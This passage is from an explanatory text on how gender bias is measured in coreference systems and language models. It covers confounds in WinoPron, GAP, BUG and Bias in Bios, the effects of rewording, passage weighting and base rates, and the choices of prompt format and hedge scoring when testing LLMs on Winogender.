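| SpanBERT-large | 82.0 | 70.1 | 71.5 | 71.6 | −0.1 |
| FLAN-T5-xxl | 97.5 | 88.8 | 90.2 | 89.9 | 0.3 |

Correcting mistakes explains only part of the drop in scores, because WinoPron also contains harder material. LingMess scored only 8.5 on "xe" sentences, and its score would have fallen by about half as much without them.

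FLAN-T5-xxl scored 8.7 points lower on WinoPron than on Winogender, mainly because the two datasets have different mixes of grammatical forms. On WinoPron, it scored 96.7 on subject forms, 90.7 on possessives and 79.1 on object forms. These scores average 88.8, but they would average 94.8 with Winogender's mix, so the mix accounts for about 6 of the 8.7 points. Object forms were the hardest for every system. Gautam and colleagues suggest that this is partly because "him" is about half as common as "he" or "his" in large collections of training text.

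Grammatical form also complicates the comparison between men and women. "Her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", so it gives a system less grammatical information than either male word. A tester who reports one score for all forms cannot tell whether a gap comes from gender or from grammatical form.

### Separating bias from inability

A system may choose the wrong person because of the pronoun's gender or because it can't do the task. One of WinoPron's two ways of telling these apart is a set of simpler sentences that mention only one person, so there is no second person to choose by mistake. LingMess scored only 2.2 on "xe" even in these sentences. It therefore fails on "xe" mostly because it can't handle the word at all, rather than because it links the word to the wrong occupation.

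The second is a procedure that uses the template pairs:

1. Keep the pairs in which the system links the pronoun to one of the two people, whether or not it is the right one.
2. Of these, keep the pairs in which the system gets both sentences right with at least one set of pronouns. This is evidence that it can do the task.
3. Look for another pronoun with which the system chooses the same person in both sentences. Choosing the occupation both times counts as a positive bias between that pronoun and the occupation, and choosing the participant both times counts as a negative one.

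In one pair of sentences, a cashier tells a customer that "his" card was declined or that "his" shift ended soon. If a system gets both right with "his" but chooses the customer both times with "her", it has a negative bias between "her" and "cashier". If it fails with every pronoun, the pair does not count as evidence of bias.

Gautam and colleagues applied this to two sizes of SpanBERT. The smaller model showed bias in a larger share of pairs, and both had more negative biases than positive ones. The larger model had a male–female gap of almost zero but still had biases about particular occupations, such as a negative bias between "she" and "plumber".

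The second step is not very strict. A system that guessed at random would get both sentences right 25 percent of the time with a given pronoun, and 68 percent of the time with at least one of the four. For each pronoun, about 29 percent of all pairs would count as biased by chance. The SpanBERT models were clearly not guessing, since they got at least half of the templates right with all four pronouns, compared with about 6 percent for random guesses. A tester who uses the procedure on a weaker system should compare its result with that of random guessing.

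The biases also varied by grammatical form. The smaller model had a positive bias between "manager" and "them" but a negative one between "manager" and "their". Gautam and colleagues conclude that each form has its own biases. But each occupation has only one pair of sentences per form, so the differences may instead come from the wording of those sentences.

### Rewording the sentences

Selvam and colleagues measured how much wording matters by changing Winogender sentences in ways that should not affect the right answer. They added clauses such as "who just returned from the beach" and adjectives such as "cruel" or "wise", and replaced words with near-synonyms, such as "stellar" with "amazing". They then measured the flip rates of five systems: SpanBERT, three sizes of the question-answering model UnifiedQA, and a Longformer-based system for long documents.

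| Flip rate | SpanBERT | UnifiedQA small | UnifiedQA base | UnifiedQA large | Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 5.8% | 5.8% | 16.7% | 15.4% | 9.2% |
| Synonyms | 7.9% | 7.5% | 17.9% | 15.8% | 12.1% |
| Clause after the occupation | 4.5% | 5.5% | 14.8% | 23.5% | 10.1% |
| Clause after the participant | 10.3% | 8.0% | 15.0% | 15.8% | 8.8% |
| Adjective after the occupation | 4.9% | 5.4% | 15.6% | 25.5% | 9.8% |

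The large UnifiedQA model had a slightly lower flip rate than the base model on the original sentences, but a much higher one when a clause or adjective followed the occupation. SpanBERT's rate more than doubled when the clause moved from one position to the other. Selvam and colleagues conclude that such tests partly measure model behavior unrelated to social bias, such as a tendency to link "she" to the nearer person.

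Some of the changes may not be gender-neutral, because the 33 adjectives include "beautiful", "gentle" and "strong", which carry gender stereotypes. The synonyms are a cleaner comparison and had smaller effects, adding between 1 and 7 flips among 240 pairs.

In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded sentences for four other tasks. In one, a model judged whether sentences about men and women feeling various emotions were positive. Of the 40 rewordings, 13 changed the conclusion of a significance test. Nine of these turned a significant difference in favor of men into an insignificant one, three did the opposite, and one reversed the direction of a significant difference.

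The direction of the bias was much less stable in another task, which measured whether a model associated character traits with men or women and originally used a single template. The model associated 67 percent of positive traits more with men when the template used "was", but only 6 percent when it used "can be described as".

The instructions given with test sentences can affect results as much as the sentences themselves. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a study of models that score other models' answers, found that adding an explicit instruction changed 9 to 32 percent of individual decisions on Winogender.

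### What survives a change of wording

A controlled test can show that a system has an effect even if rewording the sentences changes the gap. If the system reliably gives different answers to two sentences that differ only in "he" and "she", the pronoun caused the difference. If it doesn't make this mistake on a third sentence, that shows only that the effect depends on the wording. This fits the view of Rudinger and colleagues that Winogender can reveal bias but can't rule it out.

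If a system's answer changes when "he" is swapped for "she", this shows that the pronoun matters, but not that the system uses an occupational stereotype. The answer would also change if the system tended to link "she" to the nearer person. To show a stereotype, the tester needs a pattern across many occupations, with "he" favored for some and "she" for others, in sentences that balance the order of the two people.

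The larger differences between systems can also persist across versions of a test. In all eight versions of Winogender that Selvam and colleagues tested, including the original, every system had some flips, and the base and large UnifiedQA models had higher flip rates than the other three systems. Only the order within those two groups changed. A tester could reasonably conclude that SpanBERT changes its answers less often than UnifiedQA large, but not that it changes them less often than UnifiedQA small.

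More recent results on WinoBias are similar. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) added mistakes typical of English learners, such as wrong prepositions and missing articles, to the sentences, using the same mistakes in both versions of each pair. At the highest error rate, about 30 percent of words, the stereotype gap rose from 29.2 to 34.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.7 to 12.2 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The gaps of all five models stayed positive at every error rate, and the order of the models did not change.

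Kumar and colleagues gave language models WinoPron sentences with the pronoun missing and asked them to choose a male or female one. On single sentences, the choices correlated with people's stereotypes about the role. The researchers then added an opening sentence that referred to the other person as "he" or "she" but gave no information about the gender of the person the missing pronoun referred to. The correlations weakened or disappeared, and the other person's pronoun became the best predictor of the model's choice. Neither choice is wrong in this task, so the result does not show that a gap in accuracy would disappear in the same way. But it suggests that a stereotype measured in isolated sentences may not appear in longer texts.

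Selvam and colleagues recommend more varied sentences and a measure of uncertainty in place of a single number. For example, a tester could write five versions of each template and publish the gap for each version. Gaps of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 points would support a much stronger conclusion than gaps of −10, 0, 10, 20 and 30, although both sets average 10.

### A checklist for a set of sentences

- The sentences in each minimal pair differ only in the gendered word, and the two templates for each pair of people are identical up to the pronoun.
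- Each person is the right answer equally often and comes first equally often.
- Subject, object and possessive pronouns have separate scores.
- People who did not write the sentences have answered every version and agree with the gold labels.
- The authors explain how they decided what counts as a stereotype, including the country and year of any statistics.
- Simpler sentences show whether the system can do the task at all.
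- Each role appears in several wordings, and the authors publish the gap for each wording.

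## Using real text and checking that the two halves are comparable

Unlike minimal pairs, passages about women and men in real text differ in more than gender. If the passages about women happen to be harder, even a system that ignores gender will make more mistakes on them.

### How GAP balances Wikipedia

In *Mind the GAP*, Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018) built the best-known test of this kind from English Wikipedia. Each item in GAP (from "gendered ambiguous pronouns") is a passage with a pronoun and two names of the same gender. The system has to decide whether the pronoun refers to the first name, the second or neither. One passage reads, "Kathleen first appears when Theresa and Myra visit her in a prison." The two names scored are Kathleen, the right answer, and Theresa, a wrong one. Both are women, so the gender of "her" doesn't help a system choose between them.

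Fewer than 15 percent of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, and a search for suitable passages found nine masculine pronouns for every feminine one. Webster and colleagues kept a larger share of the feminine ones to make the numbers equal. They noticed that many of the feminine pronouns referred to characters in films and television. They also made the first and second names in each passage the right answer about equally often, so that a system could not do well by always choosing the first.

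Three people then judged each of 8,604 passages. All three agreed on 73 percent of them and two agreed on another 25 percent. The researchers dropped the rest, along with passages in which the pronoun referred to both names. This happened more often with feminine pronouns, for instance when a passage gave a woman's stage name and her married name, so the researchers discarded some masculine passages to restore the balance. The final set has 4,454 passages.

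Each pairing of the pronoun with one of the two names is a separate yes-or-no question, for a total of 8,908 pairs. Webster and colleagues define bias as the F1 for feminine pronouns divided by the F1 for masculine ones. A ratio of 1 means no bias, and a ratio below 1 means the system does worse on feminine pronouns.

### Opposite rankings on two sets of real text

Webster and colleagues tested Stanford's rule-based program and three systems that learn from data. They ran all four on GAP and on the pronouns and names in OntoNotes, the text that the three learning systems were trained on.

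| F1 | GAP, masculine | GAP, feminine | GAP ratio | OntoNotes, masculine | OntoNotes, feminine | OntoNotes ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford rule-based (2013) | 55.4 | 45.5 | 0.82 | 47.7 | 53.2 | 1.12 |
| Clark and Manning's system (2015) | 58.5 | 51.3 | 0.88 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 0.99 |
| Wiseman's system (2016) | 68.4 | 59.9 | 0.88 | 61.9 | 58.0 | 0.94 |
| Kenton Lee's system (2017) | 67.2 | 62.2 | 0.92 | 68.9 | 51.9 | 0.75 |

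The order of the ratios reverses between GAP and OntoNotes. Lee's system is closest to equal performance on GAP but furthest from it on OntoNotes. The rule-based program has the largest bias against women on GAP but does better on feminine pronouns than on masculine ones on OntoNotes.

Webster and colleagues find the large OntoNotes gap for Lee's system unsurprising, because most of the examples in OntoNotes are masculine. But the other three systems were trained on the same text and have much smaller gaps there, or a gap in the other direction. The small number of women in the OntoNotes test may also contribute to the gap for Lee's system. The 1,095 feminine pairs come from 104 clusters, so each woman accounts for about ten pairs on average, and a system that makes one mistake about who she is can get many pairs wrong.

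### Guessing rules that look biased

Webster and colleagues also tried simple rules that ignore gender. Picking a random name from the passage gave a ratio of 0.90, picking the name nearest to the pronoun gave 0.85, and picking the nearest name with the same grammatical role as the pronoun gave 0.94. The low ratio for random guessing suggested to the researchers that feminine pronouns in GAP have more names around them. When the rules could choose only between the two scored names, the ratios rose to 1.06, 0.94 and 1.00.

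The ratio of 0.92 for Lee's system in the first table is slightly better than the ratio for random guessing, although it looks like a bias against women when compared with 1.

Kocijan and colleagues measured the problem by marking every personal name in the 2,000 passages of GAP's test set. Passages with feminine pronouns contain 6.30 names on average, compared with 5.55 for masculine pronouns. The correct name also tends to be farther from feminine pronouns, at an average position of 2.32 when counting names outward from the pronoun, compared with 1.86 for masculine pronouns. Both differences are confounds, meaning differences other than gender between the male and female test cases that affect performance.

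Kocijan and colleagues also replaced F1 with a simpler score, because F1 penalizes some wrong answers more than others. In the passage about Kathleen, a system that answers "Theresa" gets an extra penalty for a false positive, but a system that answers "Myra" doesn't. They left out the passages in which neither scored name is right, about a tenth of the total, and counted how often a system found the right name in the rest. By this score, a rule that picks a name at random has a ratio of 0.849. A random choice is right 18.0 percent of the time among 5.55 names and 15.9 percent among 6.30, so a rough calculation gives a similar ratio, 0.88.

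### Weighting the passages

To correct for these confounds, Kocijan and colleagues give each passage a weight, so that some count for more than others in the accuracy score. The weights have to meet four conditions:

1. Among passages with a given number of names, the masculine and feminine ones have the same total weight.
2. The same is true among passages whose right answer is the nearest name, the second nearest, and so on.
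3. The masculine and feminine passages have the same total weight overall, the average weight is 1, and no weight is negative.
4. The weights are otherwise as even as possible. Formally, they minimize the sum, over every pair of passages with the same gender, of the larger of the two weights.

The fourth condition limits how much the weighting can change the score for reasons unrelated to the confounds. All four conditions are linear, so standard optimization software can find the weights.

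An invented test with 100 masculine and 100 feminine passages shows the effect. Some passages contain two names and the others contain five.

| | Masculine passages | Feminine passages | Weight of each masculine passage | Weight of each feminine passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 60 | 40 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| Five names | 40 | 60 | 1.25 | 0.83 |

With these weights, each of the four groups counts as 50 passages. Suppose system A gets 90 percent of the passages with two names right and 70 percent of those with five, whatever the gender. System B matches system A on the masculine passages but scores 5 percentage points lower on each kind of feminine passage.

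| | Masculine | Feminine | Ratio | Masculine, weighted | Feminine, weighted | Ratio, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 38% | 32% | 0.84 | 35% | 35% | 1.00 |
| System A | 82% | 78% | 0.95 | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |
| System B | 82% | 73% | 0.89 | 80% | 75% | 0.94 |

Weighting removes all of system A's apparent bias and reduces system B's gap from 9 points to 5. The number of names does not explain the remaining 5 points.

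On the real GAP passages, the weights correct the guessing rules almost perfectly:

| Ratio of feminine to masculine accuracy | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Random name | 0.849 | 1.000 |
| Nearest name | 0.776 | 1.000 |
| Second-nearest name | 0.882 | 1.000 |
| Third-nearest name | 1.347 | 1.006 |

Without weights, the rule that picks the third-nearest name seems to favor women, because the third-nearest name is the right answer more often in feminine passages than in masculine ones. The same confound can therefore look like a bias in either direction, depending on how a system works.

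A drawback of the method is that it can give a few passages very large weights. The largest is 9.72, so one masculine passage counts almost as much as ten ordinary ones. The most heavily weighted passages come from groups with many names or distant answers, where masculine passages are rare. Kocijan and colleagues therefore recommend a trimmed version, which keeps 1,670 of the 2,000 passages. It leaves out passages with more than 15 names and those in which the right answer is the fifth-nearest name or farther.

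They also considered two simpler corrections. One was to discard passages until the halves matched, but balancing both properties would have removed more than 30 percent of the test set. The other was to swap the genders, as Zhao and colleagues did with OntoNotes. In Wikipedia passages this would create false statements about historical figures and about men giving birth, and a system might respond to the falsehoods as well as to the gender.

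### What happened to real models

Kocijan and colleagues then compared the weighted and unweighted ratios of 16 coreference models. Twelve of the ratios changed by 0.01 or less, and the largest change was from 0.93 to 0.90. The ratios of the better models tended to change least.

If extra names and distant answers had caused the models' gaps, weighting should have raised their ratios toward 1. Of the ten ratios that changed, eight fell and two rose. The two that rose belonged to recurrent neural networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time. Kocijan and colleagues suggest that these models are more sensitive to the number of names and to distance than transformers, the design behind current language models. Extra names and distant answers were therefore enough to make a random guesser look biased, but they explain little of the gap in most of these models.

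Weighting also corrects only the confounds that a tester has identified. Zhang and colleagues write that GAP can be used to compare masculine and feminine pronouns "without confounding bias", partly because its creators removed passages in which the pronoun referred to both names. Removing those passages did not remove the extra names. Zhang and colleagues also found gender stereotypes in the text. "Driver" and "mechanic" appeared disproportionately near masculine pronouns, and "librarian" and "caretaker" near feminine ones.

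### Which differences to remove

A tester who kept adding conditions could weight away almost any gap, including one caused by the system. For example, if developers build a system's vocabulary mostly from text about men, text about women will contain more words missing from it. Kocijan and colleagues, who give this example, say that a tester should not weight this difference away, because it may be an important sign of bias.

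Suppose a system is right about 90 percent of passages when its vocabulary includes every word and 60 percent when it doesn't. If 10 percent of the passages about men and 30 percent of those about women contain a word outside its vocabulary, its accuracy will be 87 percent for men and 81 percent for women. Weighting the passages to equalize those shares would remove the gap, but the developers' choice of vocabulary would still cause more mistakes about women.

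A tester can tell the two cases apart by asking whether the difference would exist for any system. A passage with more names gives every system more wrong answers to choose from, but a word is unknown only to a system whose developers left it out. By this standard, the tester should correct for the number of names but not for unknown words.

If real passages about women mention more people, users will still see more mistakes about women, whatever the cause. The unweighted gap is then the better estimate of what users will experience, while the weighted gap better estimates the difference on equally hard passages. GAP's unweighted ratio is only a rough guide to performance on Wikipedia, though, because its passages were chosen for their difficulty and many of the feminine ones are about fictional characters.

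### Occupations in real sentences

GAP does not label passages as stereotypical or counter-stereotypical, so a tester cannot use it to calculate a stereotype gap. *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation* (Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky, 2021) introduced BUG, a set of 108,419 real sentences from Wikipedia and medical research that includes these labels. Levy and colleagues searched for 14 grammatical patterns in which a pronoun normally refers to someone with a particular occupation, and used US census figures to label the stereotypes.

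The patterns sometimes link a pronoun to the wrong person. In a sentence about a physician who respects "her" autonomy, "her" refers to the patient, but the patterns link it to the physician. People who checked a sample of 1,700 sentences judged 85 percent of the labels correct. On the human-checked sentences, the coreference model SpanBERT had a male–female gap of 10.2 points and a stereotype gap of 6.0.

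Levy and colleagues checked for one of the confounds found in GAP. The occupation and the pronoun were on average 6.4 words apart in stereotypical sentences and 6.3 in counter-stereotypical ones. This similarity supports the comparison behind the stereotype gap, but it does not show that the sentences about men are as hard as those about women.

BUG is also unbalanced. Masculine pronouns make up 76 percent of its pronouns, and about twice as many sentences have typically male occupations as typically female ones. Three translation models averaged 69.9 percent accuracy on BUG, compared with 47.6 percent in earlier work on artificial sentences, but the gaps were similar. Levy and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to BUG's larger share of male and stereotypical cases, which the models translate more accurately. They also published a balanced subset of 25,844 sentences for more controlled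 comparisons.

The choice of real text still matters a great deal for recent language models. In *DR.GAP*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the male–female gap of six models on both GAP and BUG before trying to reduce it.

| Male–female gap, in points | GAP | BUG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.6 | 10.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.3 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.7 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.9 | 10.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.5 | 9.0 |
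| Llama 2 Alpaca 7B | 5.5 | 10.4 |

Five of the six models look nearly unbiased on GAP, but all six have gaps of about 9 to 12 points on BUG. GPT-3.5 has the second-largest gap on GAP but the smallest on BUG. One likely reason the gaps are larger on BUG is that its pronouns can conflict with occupational stereotypes, while both names in a GAP passage fit the pronoun. BUG also has more typically male occupations than typically female ones, so a bias toward stereotypes widens the male–female gap unless the tester uses the balanced subset.

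### Predicting occupations from biographies

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, tested a task closer to recruitment. They collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations and removed the first sentence of each, which names the occupation. A system then had to predict the occupation from the rest, for example predicting "nurse" from later details such as experience in patient support. The researchers inferred each person's gender from the pronouns.

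For each occupation, they calculated the true positive rate for women minus the rate for men. This is the reverse of the male–female gap, so a negative number means the system misses a larger share of women. Overall accuracy can differ between women and men because they hold different jobs, and comparing people within one occupation avoids this confound. Suppose a system recognizes 90 percent of nurses and 70 percent of surgeons, whatever their gender. If 90 of 100 women are nurses and the other 10 are surgeons, while 90 of 100 men are surgeons and the other 10 are nurses, the system will be right about 88 percent of the women and 72 percent of the men. The overall gap is 16 points, although the gap within each occupation is zero.

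De-Arteaga and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier, and all three tended to do better on whichever gender was more common in an occupation. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women was between 0.82 and 0.86.

Such a gap can make an existing imbalance worse. Women were 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test data. The simplest classifier, which uses only which words a biography contains, recognized 71 percent of the male surgeons and 54.5 percent of the female ones. Out of 1,000 surgeons, it would find about 606 of the 854 men and 80 of the 146 women, so women would make up 11.6 percent of the surgeons it found. If a second system with the same rates then searched among those surgeons, their share would fall to about 9.2 percent.

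The researchers also removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs." from the biographies. This reduced the gaps without much effect on accuracy, but the correlations were still between 0.71 and 0.74. Other words also carry information about gender, and a classifier could use them to guess a person's gender correctly up to 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

In another experiment, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed the names and swapped the gendered words in each biography. This changed between 4.6 and 12.2 percent of the predictions, depending on the classifier. The swap isolates the effect of those words, as in a minimal pair, whereas the gap between real men and women includes everything else that differs between their biographies. The researchers suggest that men and women may describe themselves differently or have different specialties within an occupation.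 Removing these differences would tell a tester more about how the system responds to gendered words. But an estimate of harm should include them, because a recruiter using the system would still miss more of the female surgeons.

Researchers still use these biographies to test language models. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), Llama 3.1 correctly identified the occupations of 76.4 percent of women and 69.2 percent of men, a gap of about 7 points. The gaps within occupations were much larger, with a root mean square of 28.5 points. (This is the square root of the average squared gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel.) Some of the size of these gaps may be due to chance, because the test used a reduced version of the dataset, and a few people can produce a large gap in a rare occupation. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) also uses the root mean square, but its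 models choose between only two occupations for each biography.

### How the mix of people changes the result

Some measures of bias depend heavily on the base rate, which is the share of each gender in an occupation. Orgad and Belinkov showed this by testing a single model on three versions of the biographies. The first had the original mix of men and women. The other two had equal numbers in each occupation, one by repeating biographies of the less common gender and the other by discarding biographies of the more common gender.

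For each version, they calculated the gap between women and men in each occupation and correlated it with the share of women in the training data.

| Correlation with the share of women | Original mix | Balanced by repeating | Balanced by discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in true positive rate | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gap in precision | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |

The result for the true positive rate barely changed, but the result for precision reversed. Precision for women was relatively higher in occupations with many women when the model was tested on the original mix, but relatively lower in those occupations when the same model was tested on the balanced versions.

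An invented example with nurses and surgeons shows why. In the real dataset, about 91 percent of nurses and 15 percent of surgeons are women. Suppose a model recognizes 90 percent of female nurses and 70 percent of male nurses, and mistakes 20 percent of female surgeons and 10 percent of male surgeons for nurses.

| | Original mix, women | Original mix, men | Balanced, women | Balanced, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
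| Nurses in the test | 910 | 90 | 500 | 500 |
| Surgeons in the test | 150 | 850 | 500 | 500 |
| Nurses the model calls nurses | 819 | 63 | 450 | 350 |
| Surgeons the model calls nurses | 30 | 85 | 100 | 50 |
| True positive rate for "nurse" | 90% | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Precision for "nurse" | 96.5% | 42.6% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

The true positive rate depends only on the people who really are nurses, so adding or removing surgeons cannot affect it. Precision also depends on how many surgeons the model wrongly labels as nurses. The original mix has few female surgeons, so nearly every woman the model labels as a nurse is one. With equal numbers, the model's tendency to label women as nurses produces more false positives among women, and precision for women falls below precision for men.

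The opposite happens for surgeons. Precision is 39.7 points lower for women than for men in the original mix and 13.9 points higher in the balanced one. Precision is therefore higher for women in the mostly female occupation before balancing and in the mostly male one afterward, which is why the correlation changes sign.

Prediction gaps also depend on base rates. If the women and men in a test hold different jobs, even a perfect model will have a prediction gap. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) measures a gap of this kind on 30,000 of the biographies by comparing the whole range of occupations a model predicts for women and for men. The gap is 13.3 percent for the small model SmolLM2-1.7B and 28.3 percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B. But SmolLM2-1.7B is right only 28.7 percent of the time, compared with 47.1 percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, so its smaller gap is not good evidence that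 it treats women and men more fairly.

Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets for measuring bias in a model. These make sense for comparing models, because the results depend less on who is in the data. But a recruiter who searches real biographies will encounter the original mix of people, and precision on that mix is the share of people the system calls nurses who really are nurses. A tester can serve both purposes by publishing the true positive and false positive rates for each gender and occupation, along with the number of people in each group. In a test with two occupations, readers can use these figures to calculate precision for any mix.

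Balancing also causes problems when one gender is rare. Discarding biographies of female nurses until they equal those of male nurses would leave only about 180 of every 1,000. Repeating the male nurses' biographies instead would use each one about ten times, so a mistake on one would be counted about ten times.

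## Running the test on general-purpose language models

A coreference program marks the expressions in a text that refer to the same person, and a tester can compare those marks directly with the gold labels. A general-purpose language model such as GPT-4 or Llama continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To run Winogender or WinoBias on such a model, a tester has to turn each sentence into a prompt and decide what counts as the model's answer, and both choices can change the gap.

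### One sentence in five formats

In the Winogender sentence "The nurse notified the patient that his shift would be ending in an hour," the pronoun refers to the nurse. Most nurses are women, so the sentence is a "gotcha" with "his" but not with "her." A tester can present the sentence in at least five ways.

| Format | What the tester adds or changes | What the tester reads |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | Adds "'His' refers to the" | The probabilities of "nurse" and "patient" |
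| Two options | Asks whom "his" refers to, with A for the nurse and B for the patient | The letter in the reply |
| Three options | Adds C for "unknown" | The letter in the reply |
| Open question | Asks whose shift would be ending | The whole reply |
| Missing pronoun | Removes "his" | The probabilities of "his" and "her" |

The continuation format always yields an answer, because the tester only compares two probabilities. But the result can depend on how many tokens each answer has. Suppose a sentence mentions a mechanic and a construction worker. A model gives "mechanic" a probability of 0.20, "construction" a probability of 0.10, and "worker" a probability of 0.90 after "construction". Multiplying gives "construction worker" 0.09, so "mechanic" scores higher. Averaging over the two tokens, by taking the square root of 0.09, gives 0.30, so "construction worker" scores higher. *Investigating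 Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models using Confidence Disparities* (Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) adds the logarithms of the probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying. *LLaMA* (2023), the report on Meta's first Llama models, compares perplexity, which normally averages over tokens.

When answer options are lettered, a model may tend to choose the same letter regardless of the question. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) therefore ask each WinoBias question with the options in both orders and collect five replies for each order. A model that always chose A would then be right half the time on every kind of sentence, so it would show no gap.

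Adding an "unknown" option changes what the test measures. *Different Bias Under Different Criteria* (2024) offers this option for WinoBias sentences such as "The laborer eats more than the receptionist as she is on a diet." The paper measures a model's inclinations rather than its performance, so it treats the sentence as ambiguous and "unknown" as the ideal answer. In WinoBias, the sentence has one right answer, and "unknown" would be a mistake.

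When the test removes the pronoun and has the model predict it, neither "his" nor "her" is wrong, so the test measures a prediction gap rather than a performance gap. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) used this format on Winogender because the standard task was too hard for most of its small models. Testers should also record how much probability the model gives to other words, as *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* does. Otherwise a model that gives almost no probability to either pronoun can look fair.

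Models that read only from left to right pose a further problem. *The Confidence Trap* takes a pronoun's probability from the words before it. In the nurse sentence, those words are "The nurse notified the patient that", and "shift", the word that shows whom the pronoun refers to, comes later. The probability can reveal an association between nurses and women, but it can't show that the model misunderstood the sentence. One remedy is to compare the probabilities of the two complete sentences, as *Seq vs Seq* does for these models. Another is to put the pronoun last, as in GenderLex, a third test that *The Confidence Trap* uses.

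### Scoring refusals and hedges

Suppose a model answers "the nurse" when the pronoun is "her", but replies that "his" could refer to either person. If the hedge counts as wrong, this pair adds one right answer for "her" and none for "his". If it counts as neutral, "his" gets half a point. If it counts as missing, only "her" gets a score.

Over a whole test, this choice can reverse the gap. In this invented example, a model answers 100 sentences with male pronouns and the same 100 with female pronouns. With male pronouns, it gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and hedges on 10. With female pronouns, it gets 70 right and 5 wrong, and hedges on 25.

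| A hedge or refusal counts as | Male | Female | Male–female gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Neutral (half a point) | 85% | 82.5% | 2.5 points |
| Missing | 88.9% | 93.3% | −4.4 points |

On Winogender, counting hedges as wrong is usually the best choice, because crowdworkers agreed with the gold labels about 95 percent of the time, so a model that labels such a sentence ambiguous has made an error. Leaving hedges out is riskier, because the male and female scores then cover different sentences, and the model may have hedged on the hardest ones. A tester who wants to leave them out can drop both sentences of a pair when the model hedges on either. Publishing the three counts also lets readers work out what the gap could have been if the model had answered every sentence, in this case anywhere from −15 to 20 points.

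Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, find that quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, tends to widen the stereotype gap on WinoBias. They remove refusals and empty replies before scoring, but quantization also made models fail to answer more often, so the scores before and after quantization may cover somewhat different sentences.

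A bias score based only on clear answers can be almost meaningless when there are few of them. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) used four question-answering tests in which "unknown" was always correct. On one of them, Qwen2.5-32B chose "unknown" 99.89 percent of the time, yet its bias score was −1, the most anti-stereotypical score possible. The score could be that extreme only if the calculation left out the "unknown" answers, so it describes about one answer in 900.

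The prompt affects how many answers remain. When Pearman and colleagues told models to think step by step, Llama 3 8B's share of "unknown" answers rose from 43 to 76 percent on the same test. On another test, the share fell from 85 to 68 percent for QwQ, a model trained to reason before answering.

### Winogender in developers' reports

Developers used to report Winogender scores when they introduced a model. *GLaM* (2021), the report on a Google model, gives an overall accuracy of 71.7 percent, compared with 64.2 percent for GPT-3. GLaM was right on 70.8 percent of the "he" sentences and 72.5 percent of the "she" sentences. It scored 71.7 percent on both gotchas and the other sentences, so its stereotype gap was zero.

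In 2023, *LLaMA* reported scores for models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The gaps in the last two rows are calculated from these scores.

| LLaMA's accuracy on Winogender | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 66.0% | 64.7% | 69.0% | 77.5% |
| "They" forms | 72.1% | 65.0% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| "She" forms | 65.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 78.8% |
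| "He" forms | 60.8% | 62.5% | 62.1% | 72.1% |
| "She" forms, gotchas | 64.2% | 65.8% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| "He" forms, gotchas | 55.0% | 55.8% | 55.8% | 63.3% |
| **Male–female gap** | −4.2 points | −4.2 points | −4.6 points | −6.7 points |
| **Stereotype gap** | 6.7 points | 7.5 points | 11.3 points | 12.5 points |

(*LLaMA* describes gotchas as only those sentences in which the occupation is the right answer. Its percentages nevertheless fit the original set of 120 gotchas for each pronoun, which the calculation assumes.)

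All four models did better with "she" than with "he", whereas the three systems from 2018 did better with "he". The stereotype gap nearly doubled between the smallest and largest models, while accuracy rose by 11.5 points. A model whose accuracy is near chance can have only a small stereotype gap, so a more accurate model can have a larger one.

*LLaMA* treats the high scores for "they" as a likely sign of gender bias, reasoning that the model relies on an occupation's majority gender when the pronoun is gendered. The gotcha scores are better evidence of that bias. The 13B model did slightly better with "she" than with "they".

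### Kotek and colleagues' ambiguous sentences

Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, wrote new sentences because they suspected that WinoBias was in the models' training data. One of their 15 templates has a doctor phone a nurse "because she was late for the morning shift". Either person could have been late. Each template has four versions, which swap the pronoun and the order of the two occupations. A model that always chose the person mentioned first, or always chose the nurse, would give the same answers for "he" and "she", so if the answers change with the pronoun, gender is the likely reason.

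Four models from 2023, which the study does not name, each answered the 60 sentences three times. On average, they were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation when the pronoun was female, and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one when it was male. These figures measure a prediction gap, because the sentences are ambiguous and have no right answer. The models mentioned the ambiguity only 5 percent of the time.

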